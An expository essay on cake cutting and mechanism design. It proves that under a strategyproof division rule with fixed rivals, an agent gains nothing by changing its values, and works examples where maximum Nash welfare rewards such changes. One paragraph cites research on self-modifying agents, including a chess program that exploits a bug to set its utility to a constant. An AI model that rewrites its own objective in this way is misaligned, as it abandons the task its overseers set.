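# Why changing your values wins nothing under a strategyproof division rule when rivals are fixed

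## Dividing a resource among agents with different values

Fair division is the study of how to share something among agents who value its parts differently, such as two heirs who want different fields of the same estate. The divider has to ask the agents what they want, and they may answer to their own advantage. Mechanism design studies procedures with this problem, and most of that literature is about lying. An agent might instead change what it actually wants before the division, or send a representative who wants other things, in the hope of getting more. Whether this works depends on the division rule and on whether the rivals react. If the rivals do not react, it fails under any rule that never rewards lying, because the original agent could already have made any report the changed agent would make.

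### The cake

The standard model goes back to the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus in the 1940s, and its literature calls the resource a cake. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2013), in *Truth, justice, and cake cutting*, represent the cake by the interval from 0 to 1. A share X is any finite collection of subintervals, so an agent may receive several separate pieces. Each agent has a density v(x), which gives how much it values the cake at each point x, and the worth of a share is the area under the density over that share:

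V(X) = ∫ v(x) dx, taken over X.

The agent's valuation, V, is additive, meaning that two pieces that do not overlap are together worth the sum of their separate values. This leaves out cases where one piece makes another more useful, such as a field that is worth more to the owner of the barn beside it. A single point is worth nothing, so it does not matter who gets the point where a cut is made.

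Many real resources fit the model reasonably well. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, mention inheritances, divorce settlements, broadcast time for advertisements and priority access for an internet provider's customers. Chen and colleagues add a shared computing server, which each researcher can use only at certain hours.

Researchers usually scale each valuation so that the whole cake is worth 1 to every agent. An heir who would pay a million for the estate and an heir who would pay ten thousand both assign it 1. Scaling removes differences in how much agents want the whole cake but keeps how much each agent values one part relative to another. An agent therefore cannot gain by coming to want everything ten times as much, because its scaled valuation stays the same. A change of values can affect the division only if it changes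 the relative values of the parts.

A division rule takes one reported valuation from each agent and returns a division. Chen and colleagues let the rule throw away parts of the cake without penalty. Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong (2018) object in *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal* that this assumption suits cake and machine time better than land, where a strip left to nobody may lead to another dispute.

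### Fairness and maximum Nash welfare

The two main standards of fairness are proportionality and envy-freeness. A division among n agents is proportional if each agent values its own share at 1/n of the whole or more, and envy-free if no agent prefers another's share to its own. When the rule hands out the entire cake, every envy-free division is proportional, because an agent's values for the n shares add up to 1 and the share it values most must therefore be worth at least 1/n to it. With two agents, every proportional division is also envy-free, since an agent with at least half the value can't prefer the rest. With three agents, a proportional division can still cause envy, for example when an agent values its own share at 0.4 and another's at 0.6. Chen and colleagues point out that an envy-free division may not be proportional if the rule can discard cake, since discarding all of it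 leaves no one with anything to envy or with a proportional share.

One rule that meets both standards is maximum Nash welfare. Among all divisions (A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ) it picks the one with the largest product

V₁(A₁) × V₂(A₂) × … × Vₙ(Aₙ),

where the V's are the valuations that the agents reported. Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, write the objective as the geometric mean of these values, which is the nth root of the product. Taking a root does not alter which division comes out on top.

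The product favours balance. With two agents, values of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, values of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.09, and leaving either agent with nothing gives zero. In effect, the rule compares percentage gains. Suppose one small piece remains, and it would raise one agent's value from 0.20 to 0.22 or another's from 0.50 to 0.53. The second agent would gain more in absolute terms, but giving the piece to the first multiplies the product by 1.10 rather than 1.06, so it goes to the first agent, who has less.

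The rule is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Rescaling an agent's valuation does not change the result, because multiplying one valuation by ten multiplies every candidate product by ten. Several divisions may tie for the largest product, but each agent's share has the same reported value in all of them. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that within a natural family of welfare-maximising rules, only this one is both proportional and never leaves an agent worse off when the cake grows. They call it ideal for fair cake cutting, but they set strategy aside and assume that everyone's valuation is known.

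### Truthful reports

In practice an agent's valuation is private, so the rule must rely on what the agent reports. Bu, Song and Tao (2021), in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, judge whether a rule is proportional or envy-free by the reported valuations, but judge whether an agent gains by lying by that agent's true valuation. A division can therefore be fair according to the reports and still give a successful liar far more than an honest agent would have received.

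To state the property that excludes this, take one agent with true valuation V. Let R stand for the reports of all the others, and let f(W, R) be the share that the rule gives this agent when it reports W. The rule is strategyproof, or truthful, if

V(f(V, R)) ≥ V(f(W, R))

for every true valuation V, every alternative report W and every set of rival reports R, and if the same holds for each of the other agents. In words, reporting the true valuation is at least as good as any other report, whatever the others report. The V outside the brackets is the same on both sides. The agent's report determines which share arrives, and its true valuation determines what that share is worth.

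Game theorists call a strategy dominant if it is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the other agents do. A rule is strategyproof when honest reporting is a dominant strategy for every agent. Under such a rule, a lie may do an agent no harm, but it can never help, even if the agent knows every rival's report in advance.

The usual illustration is the second-price auction, in which the highest sealed bid wins but the winner pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a bicycle is worth 100 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is 80, an honest bid of 100 wins the bicycle for 80. Any other bid above 80 has the same result, and a bid below 80 forgoes a gain of 20. If the best rival bid is 120, an honest bid loses, and the bidder could win only by paying 120 for something worth 100. The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* notes that an honest bidder does as well as one who knows all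 the other bids. It contrasts this with the first-price auction, where winners pay what they bid. An honest winner there gains nothing, so bidders do better to lower their bids to just above the next highest, if they can guess it. In cake cutting no money changes hands, so a rule must discourage lies through the shares alone.

Some of the cake-cutting literature uses "strategy-proof" in a much weaker sense. Chen and colleagues describe a definition by Steven Brams and co-authors that a rule meets as long as no lie is guaranteed to bring more. Such a rule can still let an agent gain a lot by lying against its actual rivals, provided the same lie would gain nothing against some other possible rivals. That guarantee is too weak for an agent that faces particular rivals and reports and is deciding whether to change its values beforehand. The strong definition rules out any gain from lying for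 every R, including the one the agent faces.

### Lying, changing and delegating

There are three ways for an agent with valuation V to have the rule work with some other valuation W.

The agent can make a false report. It goes on valuing the cake by V and simply says W.

The agent can undergo a value modification, a real change in what it values. Before the division, it comes to value the cake by W, and it then reports W truthfully.

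The agent can also keep its values V and send a delegate who values the cake by W. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study a modern version in which advertisers and other users enter their parameters into software that plays a repeated game for them. The software plays according to the parameters it receives, so a user who enters false ones has lied to its own software. For the rivals, this is the same as facing a delegate with different values. Kolumbus and Nisan measure the user's gain by the true parameters, not by the ones the software received.

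Lying, using delegates and modifying one's own values differ even when they produce identical reports. An examiner with access to an agent's mind could expose a liar but would find a modified agent sincere. A modified agent also carries its new values into everything it does after the division, while a lie ends once the division is done. A liar or an agent that uses delegates still values the cake by V when the shares arrive, but after a value modification there may be nobody left who does.

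That last difference raises the question of whose values should measure the gain, and the answer is the agent's original values, those it held before the modification. Suppose an agent values the two halves of an estate equally and will receive the eastern half whatever it does. It values that half at 0.5. If it comes to care only about the eastern half, it will value the same land at 1, though it has received no more land. The share is still worth 0.5 by the values the agent held when it had to decide whether to change, so the change has gained it nothing by those values.

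In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues model an agent that can rewrite its own utility function, the function by which it scores outcomes. If the agent scores each future by the function it will have at that time, its best choice is to adopt a function that gives every outcome the maximum score. For example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface, uses it to set its utility to a constant 1, and then has no further reason to play good chess. An agent that foresees the effects of the change and scores the future by its present function does not use the bug, because it would win fewer games after the change. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) likewise concludes that an agent judging by its present utility function will not choose to change it.

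An additive valuation scaled to 1 cannot assign 1 to every share, since two shares that do not overlap cannot both be worth the whole. But an agent can adopt a valuation that puts all its weight on the piece it will receive anyway, as in the estate example, and so still value its share at 1.

An agent loyal to its original values may still have a reason to change them. Everitt and colleagues assume that the environment responds only to what the agent does after the modification, not to the modification itself. That assumption can fail when rivals divide a resource. A rival may notice the change and adapt to it, or the rule may use the agents' real valuations, so the agents cannot misreport them. Changing its values might then get the agent a different share, and that share could conceivably be better by its original values, which remain the standard for what counts as a gain.

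### Two regions and two agents

We can test this with a cake made of two regions of equal length, A on the left and B on the right. The first agent values each region at 0.5. The second values A at 1 and B at 0. Within a region, both agents value pieces of equal length equally.

The simplest fair rule gives each agent half of each region. The first agent receives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The second also receives 0.5, all of it from A, because B is worth nothing to it. The division is proportional, and it is envy-free because each agent values the other's share exactly as much as its own. But it is wasteful, because giving the second agent's half of B to the first would raise the first agent's total to 0.75 without lowering the second's.

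| Division | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Half of A and half of B to each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B to the first agent, A to the second | 0.5 | 1 |
| B and half of A to the first agent, half of A to the second | 0.75 | 0.5 |

All of these divisions are fair by both standards, but they differ in who benefits from the second agent's indifference to B. The best of them for the first agent gives it 0.25 more than the worst, which is a quarter of the cake by its own valuation.

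Cutting each region in half is strategyproof because the rule ignores the reports, but the boundary between A and B must be fixed beforehand. In their work on Nash welfare, Bei and colleagues describe what can happen otherwise. A rule might infer the regions from the reports, treating any stretch over which no agent's density changes as one region, and always give the second agent the left half of each. If the reports are honest, they separate A from B, and the second agent gets half of A. If the second agent instead claims to value the whole cake evenly, there is only one region to cut, and its left half is the whole of A, so the agent's share rises from 0.5 to 1.

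With the boundary fixed, the first agent gets half of each region regardless of what it reports or comes to want, and that share is worth 0.5 by its original values. Rules that try to avoid the waste have to use the agents' reports, so what an agent wants, or seems to want, affects what it receives. Under such a rule, can the first agent get more by changing its values than by honestly reporting the ones it has?

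## Why new values cannot win more under a strategyproof rule

An agent cannot win more by changing its values if the rule is strategyproof and its rivals' reports stay the same. Let V be the agent's original valuation, W the valuation it adopts before the division, R its rivals' reports and f the rule. The proof has four steps.

1. If the agent keeps its values, it reports V and receives the share f(V, R), which it values at V(f(V, R)).
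2. If the agent changes its values to W, it sends some report Q and receives f(Q, R). By its original values that share is worth V(f(Q, R)).
3. The unchanged agent could also have sent Q. The rule responds only to reports, so it would have returned the same share, f(Q, R).
4. Under a strategyproof rule, no report serves an agent with valuation V better than the truth. Therefore V(f(V, R)) ≥ V(f(Q, R)).

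The left side is what the agent gets by keeping its values, and the right side is what it gets by changing them, both measured by V. The new valuation W appears on neither side. It can affect the division only through the report the agent sends, and the agent could have sent the same report without changing its values.

In the second-price auction for the bicycle, a change of values can hurt the bidder. If it comes to value the bicycle at 150 instead of 100 and the best rival bid is 120, it wins and pays 120, a loss of 20 by its original values. If the best rival bid is 80 and its value drops from 100 to 60, it loses an auction that would have gained it 20. If its value drops only to 90 against the same rival bid, it still wins and pays 80.

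### Lies, mistakes and costs

The proof allows Q to be any report. After its values change, an honest agent reports its new values, W, while a dishonest one reports something else. If it reports its old values, it gets exactly the share it would have had without the change. An agent that misjudges its new values or fills in the form wrongly still sends a report it could have sent before the change.

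The changed agent might also choose its report at random. Suppose it sends Q₁ with probability p and Q₂ otherwise. By its original values it can then expect

p × V(f(Q₁, R)) + (1 − p) × V(f(Q₂, R)).

Neither of the two worths in this average is greater than V(f(V, R)), so the average isn't either. The same is true if the agent doesn't know what its rivals will report. The inequality holds for every R, so it also holds on average over whatever reports the agent thinks likely, provided that the change doesn't affect how likely those reports are.

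Even a shrewd delegate does no better for the agent than honest reporting. The delegate can only send a report that the agent could have sent itself, and under a strategyproof rule none of those reports does better than the honest one, which takes no shrewdness to send.

Changing one's values may also take time or money, such as months of training or a delegate's fee. If this loss is worth c in units of the original valuation, the changed agent ends up with V(f(Q, R)) − c, which is even less. The proof leaves out any benefits a change may have outside the division. For example, someone who loses the taste for an expensive hobby may be glad of it for other reasons.

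### Choosing from a menu

When the rivals' reports are fixed, the shares that an agent could obtain by some report make up what economists call its menu. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) restates Peter Hammond's 1979 theorem that a rule is strategyproof if and only if every agent that reports truthfully always receives its favourite share from its menu. If the rule is strategyproof, a truthful report gets the agent a share it likes at least as much as any it could get with another report, so that share is its favourite on the menu. Conversely, if a truthful agent always receives its favourite share, no lie can get it a better one, because every share it could get by lying is also on the menu.

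The menu depends on the rivals' reports but not on the agent's own. Suppose three heirs divide three fields, and the rule goes through the heirs in a fixed order, giving each the remaining field that heir reports valuing most. The second heir values the north field at 0.5, the east at 0.3 and the south at 0.2, and the first heir takes the north. The second heir's menu is now the east and south fields, and she gets the east if she reports honestly. If she starts to care twice as much about the north field, she still gets the east, because the north is not on her menu. If she starts to like the south field best, she gets the south, which is worth 0.1 less than the east by her old values. A value modification can change which item the agent picks from the menu, but it cannot add items to the menu. Judged by the old values, it makes no difference if the agent picks the same item and does harm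 if the agent picks a worse one.

Menus vary in size. In the auction with a best rival bid of 80, the menu has two items: the bicycle for 80, and nothing. When the rule cuts regions A and B in half regardless of the reports, the menu has one item. *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* (2026) considers agents who each have an ideal amount of a good and dislike receiving more or less. It shows that if an agent's ideal amount is on its menu, a strategyproof rule must give it that amount.

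The menu is often hard to see from the way a rule works. Clearing houses that match doctors to hospitals use Deferred Acceptance, a procedure in which applicants propose to hospitals and each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicant so far. Gonczarowski and colleagues find an applicant's menu by running the procedure without that applicant and with the hospitals proposing. The menu contains every hospital that ranks the applicant above the doctor it got in this trial run, and the applicant's real match is their favourite hospital on the menu. A doctor who comes to love an unpopular hospital therefore gets no closer to the popular one they originally wanted.

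An agent needs a better menu to do better by its original values. In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2025) prove that one strategyproof rule is at least as good for an agent as another in every case exactly when the first rule's menu always includes everything on the second's. They assume that any item could be some possible agent's sole favourite. This is true of the three fields but not of a cake, because the whole cake is always at least as good as any part.

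### When the rule is not strategyproof

Now suppose that a rule f is not strategyproof. Then there is at least one case in which a lie pays. Some agent with valuation V, facing some reports R, does better by reporting a false valuation W:

V(f(W, R)) > V(f(V, R)).

Suppose this agent really adopts W and then reports honestly. The rule receives the same reports as it would if the agent had only pretended to hold W, so it returns the same share. By the agent's original values, this share is worth more than the one it would otherwise have had.

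A rule is immune to modification if an honest agent can never gain, by its original values, from adopting another valuation that the rule permits. That is, V(f(V, R)) ≥ V(f(W, R)) for every permitted V and W and every R. The same inequality defines strategyproofness, with W as a false report instead of a new valuation. So on any given set of valuations, the immune rules are exactly the strategyproof ones.

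The rule that infers the regions of the cake from the reports, for example, is not immune. Under that rule, the second agent could get all of A instead of half by claiming to value the whole cake evenly, and it would get the same share if it really came to value the cake that way. But under its new values, all of A is worth only 0.5, so the agent might not see the larger share as a gain.

This gain depends on the agent reporting its new values honestly, but under a rule that is not strategyproof, those values may give it a new reason to lie. Suppose an agent values A and B at 0.5 each, and the rule responds to its reports as follows.

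| Report | Share received | Worth by original values | Worth by new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values: 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B | Half of A and half of B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New values: 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B | Half of A and all of B | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Some third valuation | 80 per cent of A | 0.4 | 0.72 |

If the agent adopts the new values and reports them, it gains 0.25 by its original values. But an agent with the new values would rather have most of A, so if it is willing to lie, it will send the third report and end up with 0.4 by its original values, less than if it had not changed. The agent can secure the gain only if its new self or a delegate reports honestly, or if the rule uses actual valuations instead of reports.

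Also, if a rule is not strategyproof, an agent can gain by changing its values in at least one case, but not necessarily in others. Under maximum Nash welfare, for instance, some changes help the agent and others hurt it, and the agent has to know something about its rivals' reports to tell which.

### Games without reported values

In many procedures for dividing things, agents place bids, name amounts or choose from a list instead of reporting valuations. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) calls such a procedure a "game form", which specifies the outcome of every combination of strategies but not what the players want.

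Write g(s, t) for the share an agent receives when it plays s and its rivals play t. In some game forms, every agent has a dominant strategy whatever its valuation, although agents with different valuations may have different ones. Let σ(V) be the dominant strategy of an agent with valuation V. Then

V(g(σ(V), t)) ≥ V(g(s, t))

for every other strategy s and whatever the rivals play. This is enough to extend the result. A changed agent plays some s, and the original agent could have played it too but does at least as well with σ(V).

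Suppose the bicycle goes to the highest bidder, who pays twice the second-highest bid. A bidder who values it at 100 wants to win only when the best rival bid is below 50, and bidding 50 achieves this whatever the others do. Bidding 50 is therefore a dominant strategy, even though it understates the bidder's value. If that value rises to 150, the bidder will bid 75. Against a rival bid of 60, it then wins and pays 120, which is 20 more than the bicycle was worth to it under its original values.

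The revelation principle connects games like this with rules that ask for valuations. It states that for any simultaneous game in which every agent has a dominant strategy for every permitted valuation, there is a strategyproof rule with the same outcomes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its scientific background to that year's economics prize, credits Gibbard with the first version. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, prove it by constructing a rule that plays the game on the agents' behalf. The rule asks each agent for its valuation, works out the dominant strategy for that valuation and enters it in the game. Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides, writes the construction much like this:

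f(V₁, …, Vₙ) = g(σ₁(V₁), …, σₙ(Vₙ)).

To check that f is strategyproof, consider an agent with valuation V that reports W. The rule will play σ(W) for it rather than σ(V). But σ(V) is dominant for an agent with valuation V, so it does at least as well as σ(W) against anything, including the strategies that the rule plays for the rivals. Writing σ(R) for those strategies,

V(f(V, R)) = V(g(σ(V), σ(R))) ≥ V(g(σ(W), σ(R))) = V(f(W, R)).

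In the auction with the doubled price, each bidder reports what the bicycle is worth to them, and the new rule enters half that value as their bid. The winner pays twice the second-highest bid, which equals the second-highest reported value, so this is an ordinary second-price auction.

The proof about value modification does not need the revelation principle, because the inequality for dominant strategies already applies to the game itself. The principle shows that we lose no generality by studying only rules in which agents report their valuations. If no strategyproof rule can produce a certain division from the agents' values, no simultaneous game with dominant strategies can either.

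Games with dominant strategies are fairly rare, however. Gibbard proved that if players may have any preferences over the outcomes, only trivial game forms can guarantee everyone a dominant strategy. Division allows more possibilities because each agent cares only about its own share and prefers more to less. But Dasgupta and colleagues prove a negative result for two consumers who share fixed stocks of several goods, always want more of each good, and prefer mixtures to extremes. If a rule is truthful for all such preferences and Pareto optimal, one consumer is a dictator and takes everything. Although these preferences differ from the additive valuations used for cakes, cutting A and B in half likewise kept the agents honest but created waste.

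### Best replies and fixed rivals

Part of the result holds in any simultaneous game, whether or not the rule is strategyproof. When the rivals' strategies are fixed, the original agent's best reply is the strategy that gets it the most, measured by its original values V. An agent that changes its values can't do better than this by V, because the original agent could have played any strategy the changed agent plays.

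In a first-price auction, an honest winner pays its full value and gains nothing. Suppose a bicycle is worth 100 to a buyer, the best rival bid is 80, and bids are whole numbers. If the buyer sends a delegate who values the bicycle at 81 and bids honestly, the delegate wins it for 81 and the buyer gains 19. That is better than bidding 100 honestly, but the buyer could have gained the same 19 by bidding 81 in person. In a game like this, new values can make up for an agent's honesty or its ignorance of the other bids, but they can't do better than an agent that knows the other bids and is willing to bid below its true value.

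Under a strategyproof rule, an agent does best by reporting its values honestly, whatever its rivals do. It loses nothing by not lying or by not knowing the other reports, so there is no loss for new values to make up for.

The proof has so far held the rivals' reports fixed. In most games this has to be assumed, but under a strategyproof rule it follows from the rivals' own interests, because each rival's best report is its true valuation both before and after the agent's values change. In a first-price auction, by contrast, a rival that learns of the agent's new values would adjust its bid. If the rival also values the bicycle at 100 and hears that the delegate will bid 81, it will bid 82. Dasgupta and colleagues note that with dominant strategies a player's best strategy does not depend on what the others play. Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, add that the agents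 need not think about each other's motives or rationality.

Börgers and Li describe two ways of selling a single object that show the difference. With a posted price, an outsider sets the price and the sale goes ahead only if both parties agree. With a price cap, an outsider sets a maximum, the seller may ask for less, and the buyer accepts or refuses. Suppose a buyer values a painting at 90. At a posted price of 70, the buyer gains 20. If the buyer comes to value the painting at 60, it refuses to buy and loses that gain. Under a cap of 100, a seller who knows the buyer's valuation will ask for 90, so the buyer gains nothing. If the buyer comes to value the painting at 60, and the seller knows this and would rather sell at 60 than keep it, the price falls to 60 and the buyer gains 30 by its original values. The seller's best price depends on the buyer's valuation, so the seller's asking price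 does not stay fixed. In *Market design with endogenous preferences*, Heifetz, Segev and Talley model bargaining between one buyer and one seller in which distorted valuations emerge from the negotiation itself.

Even under a strategyproof rule, rivals may react without having a reason to. A rival may have several dominant strategies, which must all be equally good for it because each is at least as good as the others. It can switch between them without losing anything, but its choice can still affect everyone else. Dasgupta and colleagues construct a truthful rule for two players in which each is indifferent between the truth and one particular lie, and if both tell that lie, the outcome is not Pareto optimal. This problem cannot arise when players are never indifferent between different outcomes. Indifference is common in cake division, though. The second agent in the two-region example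 does not care what happens to B. A rival like that could in principle choose its report according to how it feels about the agent's new values.

Gonczarowski and colleagues point out that real participants in strategyproof mechanisms often play strategies worse than honesty, perhaps because they do not realise that the mechanism is strategyproof. Such mistakes by rivals do not affect the proof on their own, since the inequality holds for every R, including foolish reports. They matter only if the agent's change of values causes rivals to make different mistakes, as might happen if a rival wrongly believed that it should copy the agent's report.

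### What the proof takes for granted

In the third step of the proof, the original agent sends the report that the changed agent would have sent. This step works only if the rule accepts the same reports from the agent before and after the change. Suppose instead that an examiner detects and rejects any false report. The rule gives an agent with the original values half of A and half of B, worth 0.5 by those values. It gives an agent with some other valuation W half of A and all of B, worth 0.75 by the original values. The examiner would reject a report of W from the original agent, so that agent does best by reporting honestly. If the agent comes to hold W, the examiner accepts that report, and the agent gains 0.25 by its original values.

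Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, study cases in which the messages an agent can send depend on its true characteristics, and determine when the revelation principle still holds. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) notes that the principle relies on every type of agent being able to report every other type. The proof by simulation depends on this assumption because it compares σ(V) with σ(W). If an agent with valuation V could never have played σ(W) in the original game, the dominance of σ(V) does not show that σ(V) is at least as good for the agent as σ(W).

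Costly lies cause a similar problem. Kephart and Conitzer, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, consider agents that can pass for another type only at a cost, such as the effort of making the pretence convincing. If a lie would gain an agent 0.1 but cost it 0.2 to keep up, the agent will tell the truth. But an agent that really changes its values has no pretence to keep up, so it gains overall if the change costs less than 0.1. A rule that is truthful only because lying is costly is therefore not immune to modification. For a rule to be immune, the shares alone must make telling the truth the agent's best option.

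The agent's original valuation must also belong to the set of valuations for which the rule is strategyproof. Some rules are strategyproof only for simple valuations. Under such a rule, every report available to an agent with a more complicated valuation is somewhat false, and strategyproofness does not determine which one is best. The new valuation can be outside this set, as long as the changed agent sends a report that the rule accepts.

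In the proof, V measures only the agent's own share. An agent that also cares what its rivals get, out of spite or affection, might gain from a change of values that alters their shares but not its own. Basteck and Lojkine call an agent's influence on its own outcome its freedom and its influence on other agents' outcomes its power over them. A strategyproof rule may leave an agent with a lot of power, but an agent that cares only about its own share gains nothing from using it.

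The result also requires that the agent not care about the report itself. In *Report-dependent utility and strategy-proofness* (Meisner 2021), participants dislike rejection and enjoy getting their declared first choice, so a match is worth less to them the lower they ranked it. Suppose a pupil values school A at 1 and school B at 0.9, has a 5 per cent chance of a place at A, and is sure of a place at B. If they rank B second, disappointment lowers its value to them by 0.01. Ranking the schools honestly then gives them an expected value of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.89 = 0.8955, while ranking B first gives them 0.9. A pupil who always ranks honestly would therefore gain slightly, by their original values, from coming to prefer B.

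The agents must also move simultaneously. If rivals see the agent's move before making their own, their moves may change with it even when their strategies (their plans for how to respond) stay fixed.

Finally, the agent must be the only one to change. The inequality has the same R on both sides, so it does not apply when two agents change their values together and each faces a different report from the other. In that case, both may gain. Dasgupta and colleagues treat protection against groups as a separate, stronger requirement, under which at least one member must be no better off whenever a group jointly departs from its prescribed strategies.

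## Nash bargaining and maximum Nash welfare reward new values

Maximum Nash welfare is not strategyproof, and in the two-region example an honest agent can gain from changing its values. The first agent values regions A and B at 0.5 each. The second values only A and reports this honestly throughout.

The first agent gets B in any case, because B is worth nothing to the second. Let s be the fraction of A that the first agent also gets. Its share is then worth 0.5 + 0.5s to it, the second agent's share is worth 1 − s, and the rule maximises

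(0.5 + 0.5s)(1 − s) = 0.5(1 − s²).

This is largest at s = 0, so the first agent gets B, worth 0.5, and the second gets all of A.

Now suppose the first agent comes to value A at 0.99 and B at 0.01, and reports these values. The product becomes

(0.01 + 0.99s)(1 − s).

Its slope, 0.98 − 1.98s, reaches zero at s = 0.98/1.98, or about 0.495. The first agent still gets B, and now also gets 49.5 per cent of A. By its original values, this share is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.495, or about 0.747, a gain of almost a quarter of the cake's value. The second agent gets less of A, so its own share falls from 1 to 0.505.

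The first agent gains because the rule compares percentage gains. Before the change, the first agent holds B, worth 0.5 to it, and one hundredth of A would add 0.005, or 1 per cent. The second agent would lose 1 per cent by giving up that share, so there is no reason to move it. After the change, B is worth only 0.01 to the first agent, and one hundredth of A would almost double the value of what it has, so the rule gives it part of A. The first agent still keeps B, because nobody else wants it.

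If the agent's new value for A is a, where 0.5 ≤ a < 1, the same calculation gives s = 1 − 1/(2a).

| New value of A | New value of B | Fraction of A received | Worth by original values | Worth by new values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.583 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.444 | 0.722 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.747 | 0.5 |

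By its new values, the first agent's share is always worth 0.5, while B alone would be worth only 1 − a. By its original values, the gain grows towards 0.25 but can't exceed it, because the rule is proportional and the second agent therefore always keeps at least half of A. The first agent shouldn't lose its taste for B entirely, because if neither agent reports wanting B, the rule may give it to the second agent or throw it away. The first agent is then left with half of A, worth 0.25 by its original values.

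A change in the other direction can leave the agent worse off. An agent that starts out valuing A at 0.9 and B at 0.1 gets B and 44 per cent of A, which together are worth 0.5 to it. If it comes to value both equally, it gets only B, which is worth 0.1 by its original values.

The agent could have won the same share by lying against the same rival report, so the change in values matters only for agents that will not or cannot lie. In this example, the changed agent also has little reason to start lying. Under its new values, honesty gets it 0.5, and a lie could get it at most B and half of A, which it values at 0.505.

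### The incentive ratio

Bei and colleagues measure how far a rule is from being strategyproof by its incentive ratio, the largest factor by which any agent could multiply the worth of its share by lying. In the notation used so far, it is the upper limit of

V(f(W, R)) / V(f(V, R))

over all true valuations V, false reports W, rival reports R and numbers of agents. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. The ratio also limits what an honest agent can gain from changing its values, since adopting W has the same effect on the division as claiming it.

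The ratio for maximum Nash welfare is 2. Bei and colleagues trace this bound for homogeneous divisible goods, such as flour and oil, to earlier work on Fisher markets, where buyers spend fixed budgets at prices that clear the market. With equal budgets, these markets produce the same division as maximum Nash welfare. Bei and colleagues also prove the bound for cake cutting, where an agent can misreport the boundaries between regions as well. Their proof covers densities that are constant on each of finitely many intervals, and it holds even if the rule must allocate the whole cake.

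The proof uses a test for whether a division maximizes the product of the agents' values for their shares. For each piece, the test divides each agent's density there by the value of that agent's whole share. The division passes if each piece's holder has the highest ratio for it, so nobody else would gain a larger percentage from that piece.

Suppose an agent with valuation V and density v reports a valuation W with density w, and receives the share S.

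1. Remove from S every point where the lie inflated the agent's ratio more than twofold, that is, where w(x)/W(S) is more than twice v(x)/V(S). By V, the points removed are worth less than half of S.
2. From the rest, choose a part T worth exactly V(S)/2. An honest agent that held only T would have the ratio v(x)/V(T) = 2v(x)/V(S), which is at least w(x)/W(S). The liar's ratio was at least as high as every rival's, so the honest agent's is too.
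3. Now imagine a smaller cake, made up of T and the rivals' shares. By the test, an honest agent would get at least V(T) from it.
4. Under this rule nobody is worse off when the cake grows, as Segal-Halevi and Sziklai showed. From the whole cake, honesty therefore gets the agent at least V(T), half of what the lie got it.

With n agents, the ratio can come arbitrarily close to 2 − 1/n. For ten agents, Bei and colleagues' example amounts to a cake with three regions of equal length. One agent values the first at 10/19, the second at 9/19 and the third at nothing. Each of its nine rivals values the first at nothing, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0.9. If everyone reports honestly, the agent gets the first region, worth about 0.53 to it, and the rivals share the other two. Suppose the agent instead adopts its rivals' values but still values the first region very slightly. It then gets the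 first region and almost all of the second, which together are worth nearly the whole cake by its original values but only about a tenth of it by its new ones.

For two agents the formula gives 3/2, and the two-region example comes close, since 0.747/0.5 is about 1.49. Bei and colleagues also give an envy-free rule for two agents with a ratio of only 4/3. For each agent, the rule finds the point that cuts the cake into halves of equal value to that agent. It gives each agent the outer stretch on its own side, then splits the stretch between the two points so that each agent gets at least half of its value for that stretch. But they show that if every agent must receive a single connected piece, the ratio of any envy-free rule grows in proportion to the number of agents.

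The incentive ratio measures only the largest possible gain, and an agent that misjudges its rivals may lose by the same change. Suppose the second agent in the two-region example values A at 0.98 and B at 0.02, instead of not wanting B at all. An honest first agent with its original values still gets B, worth 0.5. But if it has come to value A at 0.99, it values B less than its rival does, so the rule gives B to the rival and gives the first agent 51 per cent of A, worth about 0.26 by its original values. A milder change, to 0.9 and 0.1, would have raised its share to 0.72 against either rival. Bei and colleagues argue that a rule with some incentive to lie may be acceptable, because agents often lack the information about each other that they need to lie successfully.

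### Bargaining over one good

If the resource is the same throughout, like a sack of flour, agents with additive valuations have no values to change, because half the sack is worth 0.5 to everyone. Bargaining theory also covers agents for whom each extra handful is worth less than the last. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If both would get nothing without one, maximum Nash welfare maximizes the same product.

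Suppose an agent's utility from a share x of the flour is √x, and its rival's utility from the rest is 1 − x. The agent's utility function is concave, so it flattens as the share grows, which makes the agent risk-averse. It likes a guaranteed quarter of the flour, with utility √0.25 = 0.5, as much as a coin toss for all of it. Nash's solution maximises √x · (1 − x). Setting the slope to zero gives 1 − x = 2x, so the agent gets 1/3 and its rival 2/3.

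If the agent becomes risk-neutral, with utility x, the product becomes x(1 − x) and the agent gets 1/2. By its original utility function, its utility rises from √(1/3), about 0.58, to √(1/2), about 0.71. The agent prefers the larger share both before and after the change, because both utility functions increase with the amount of flour.

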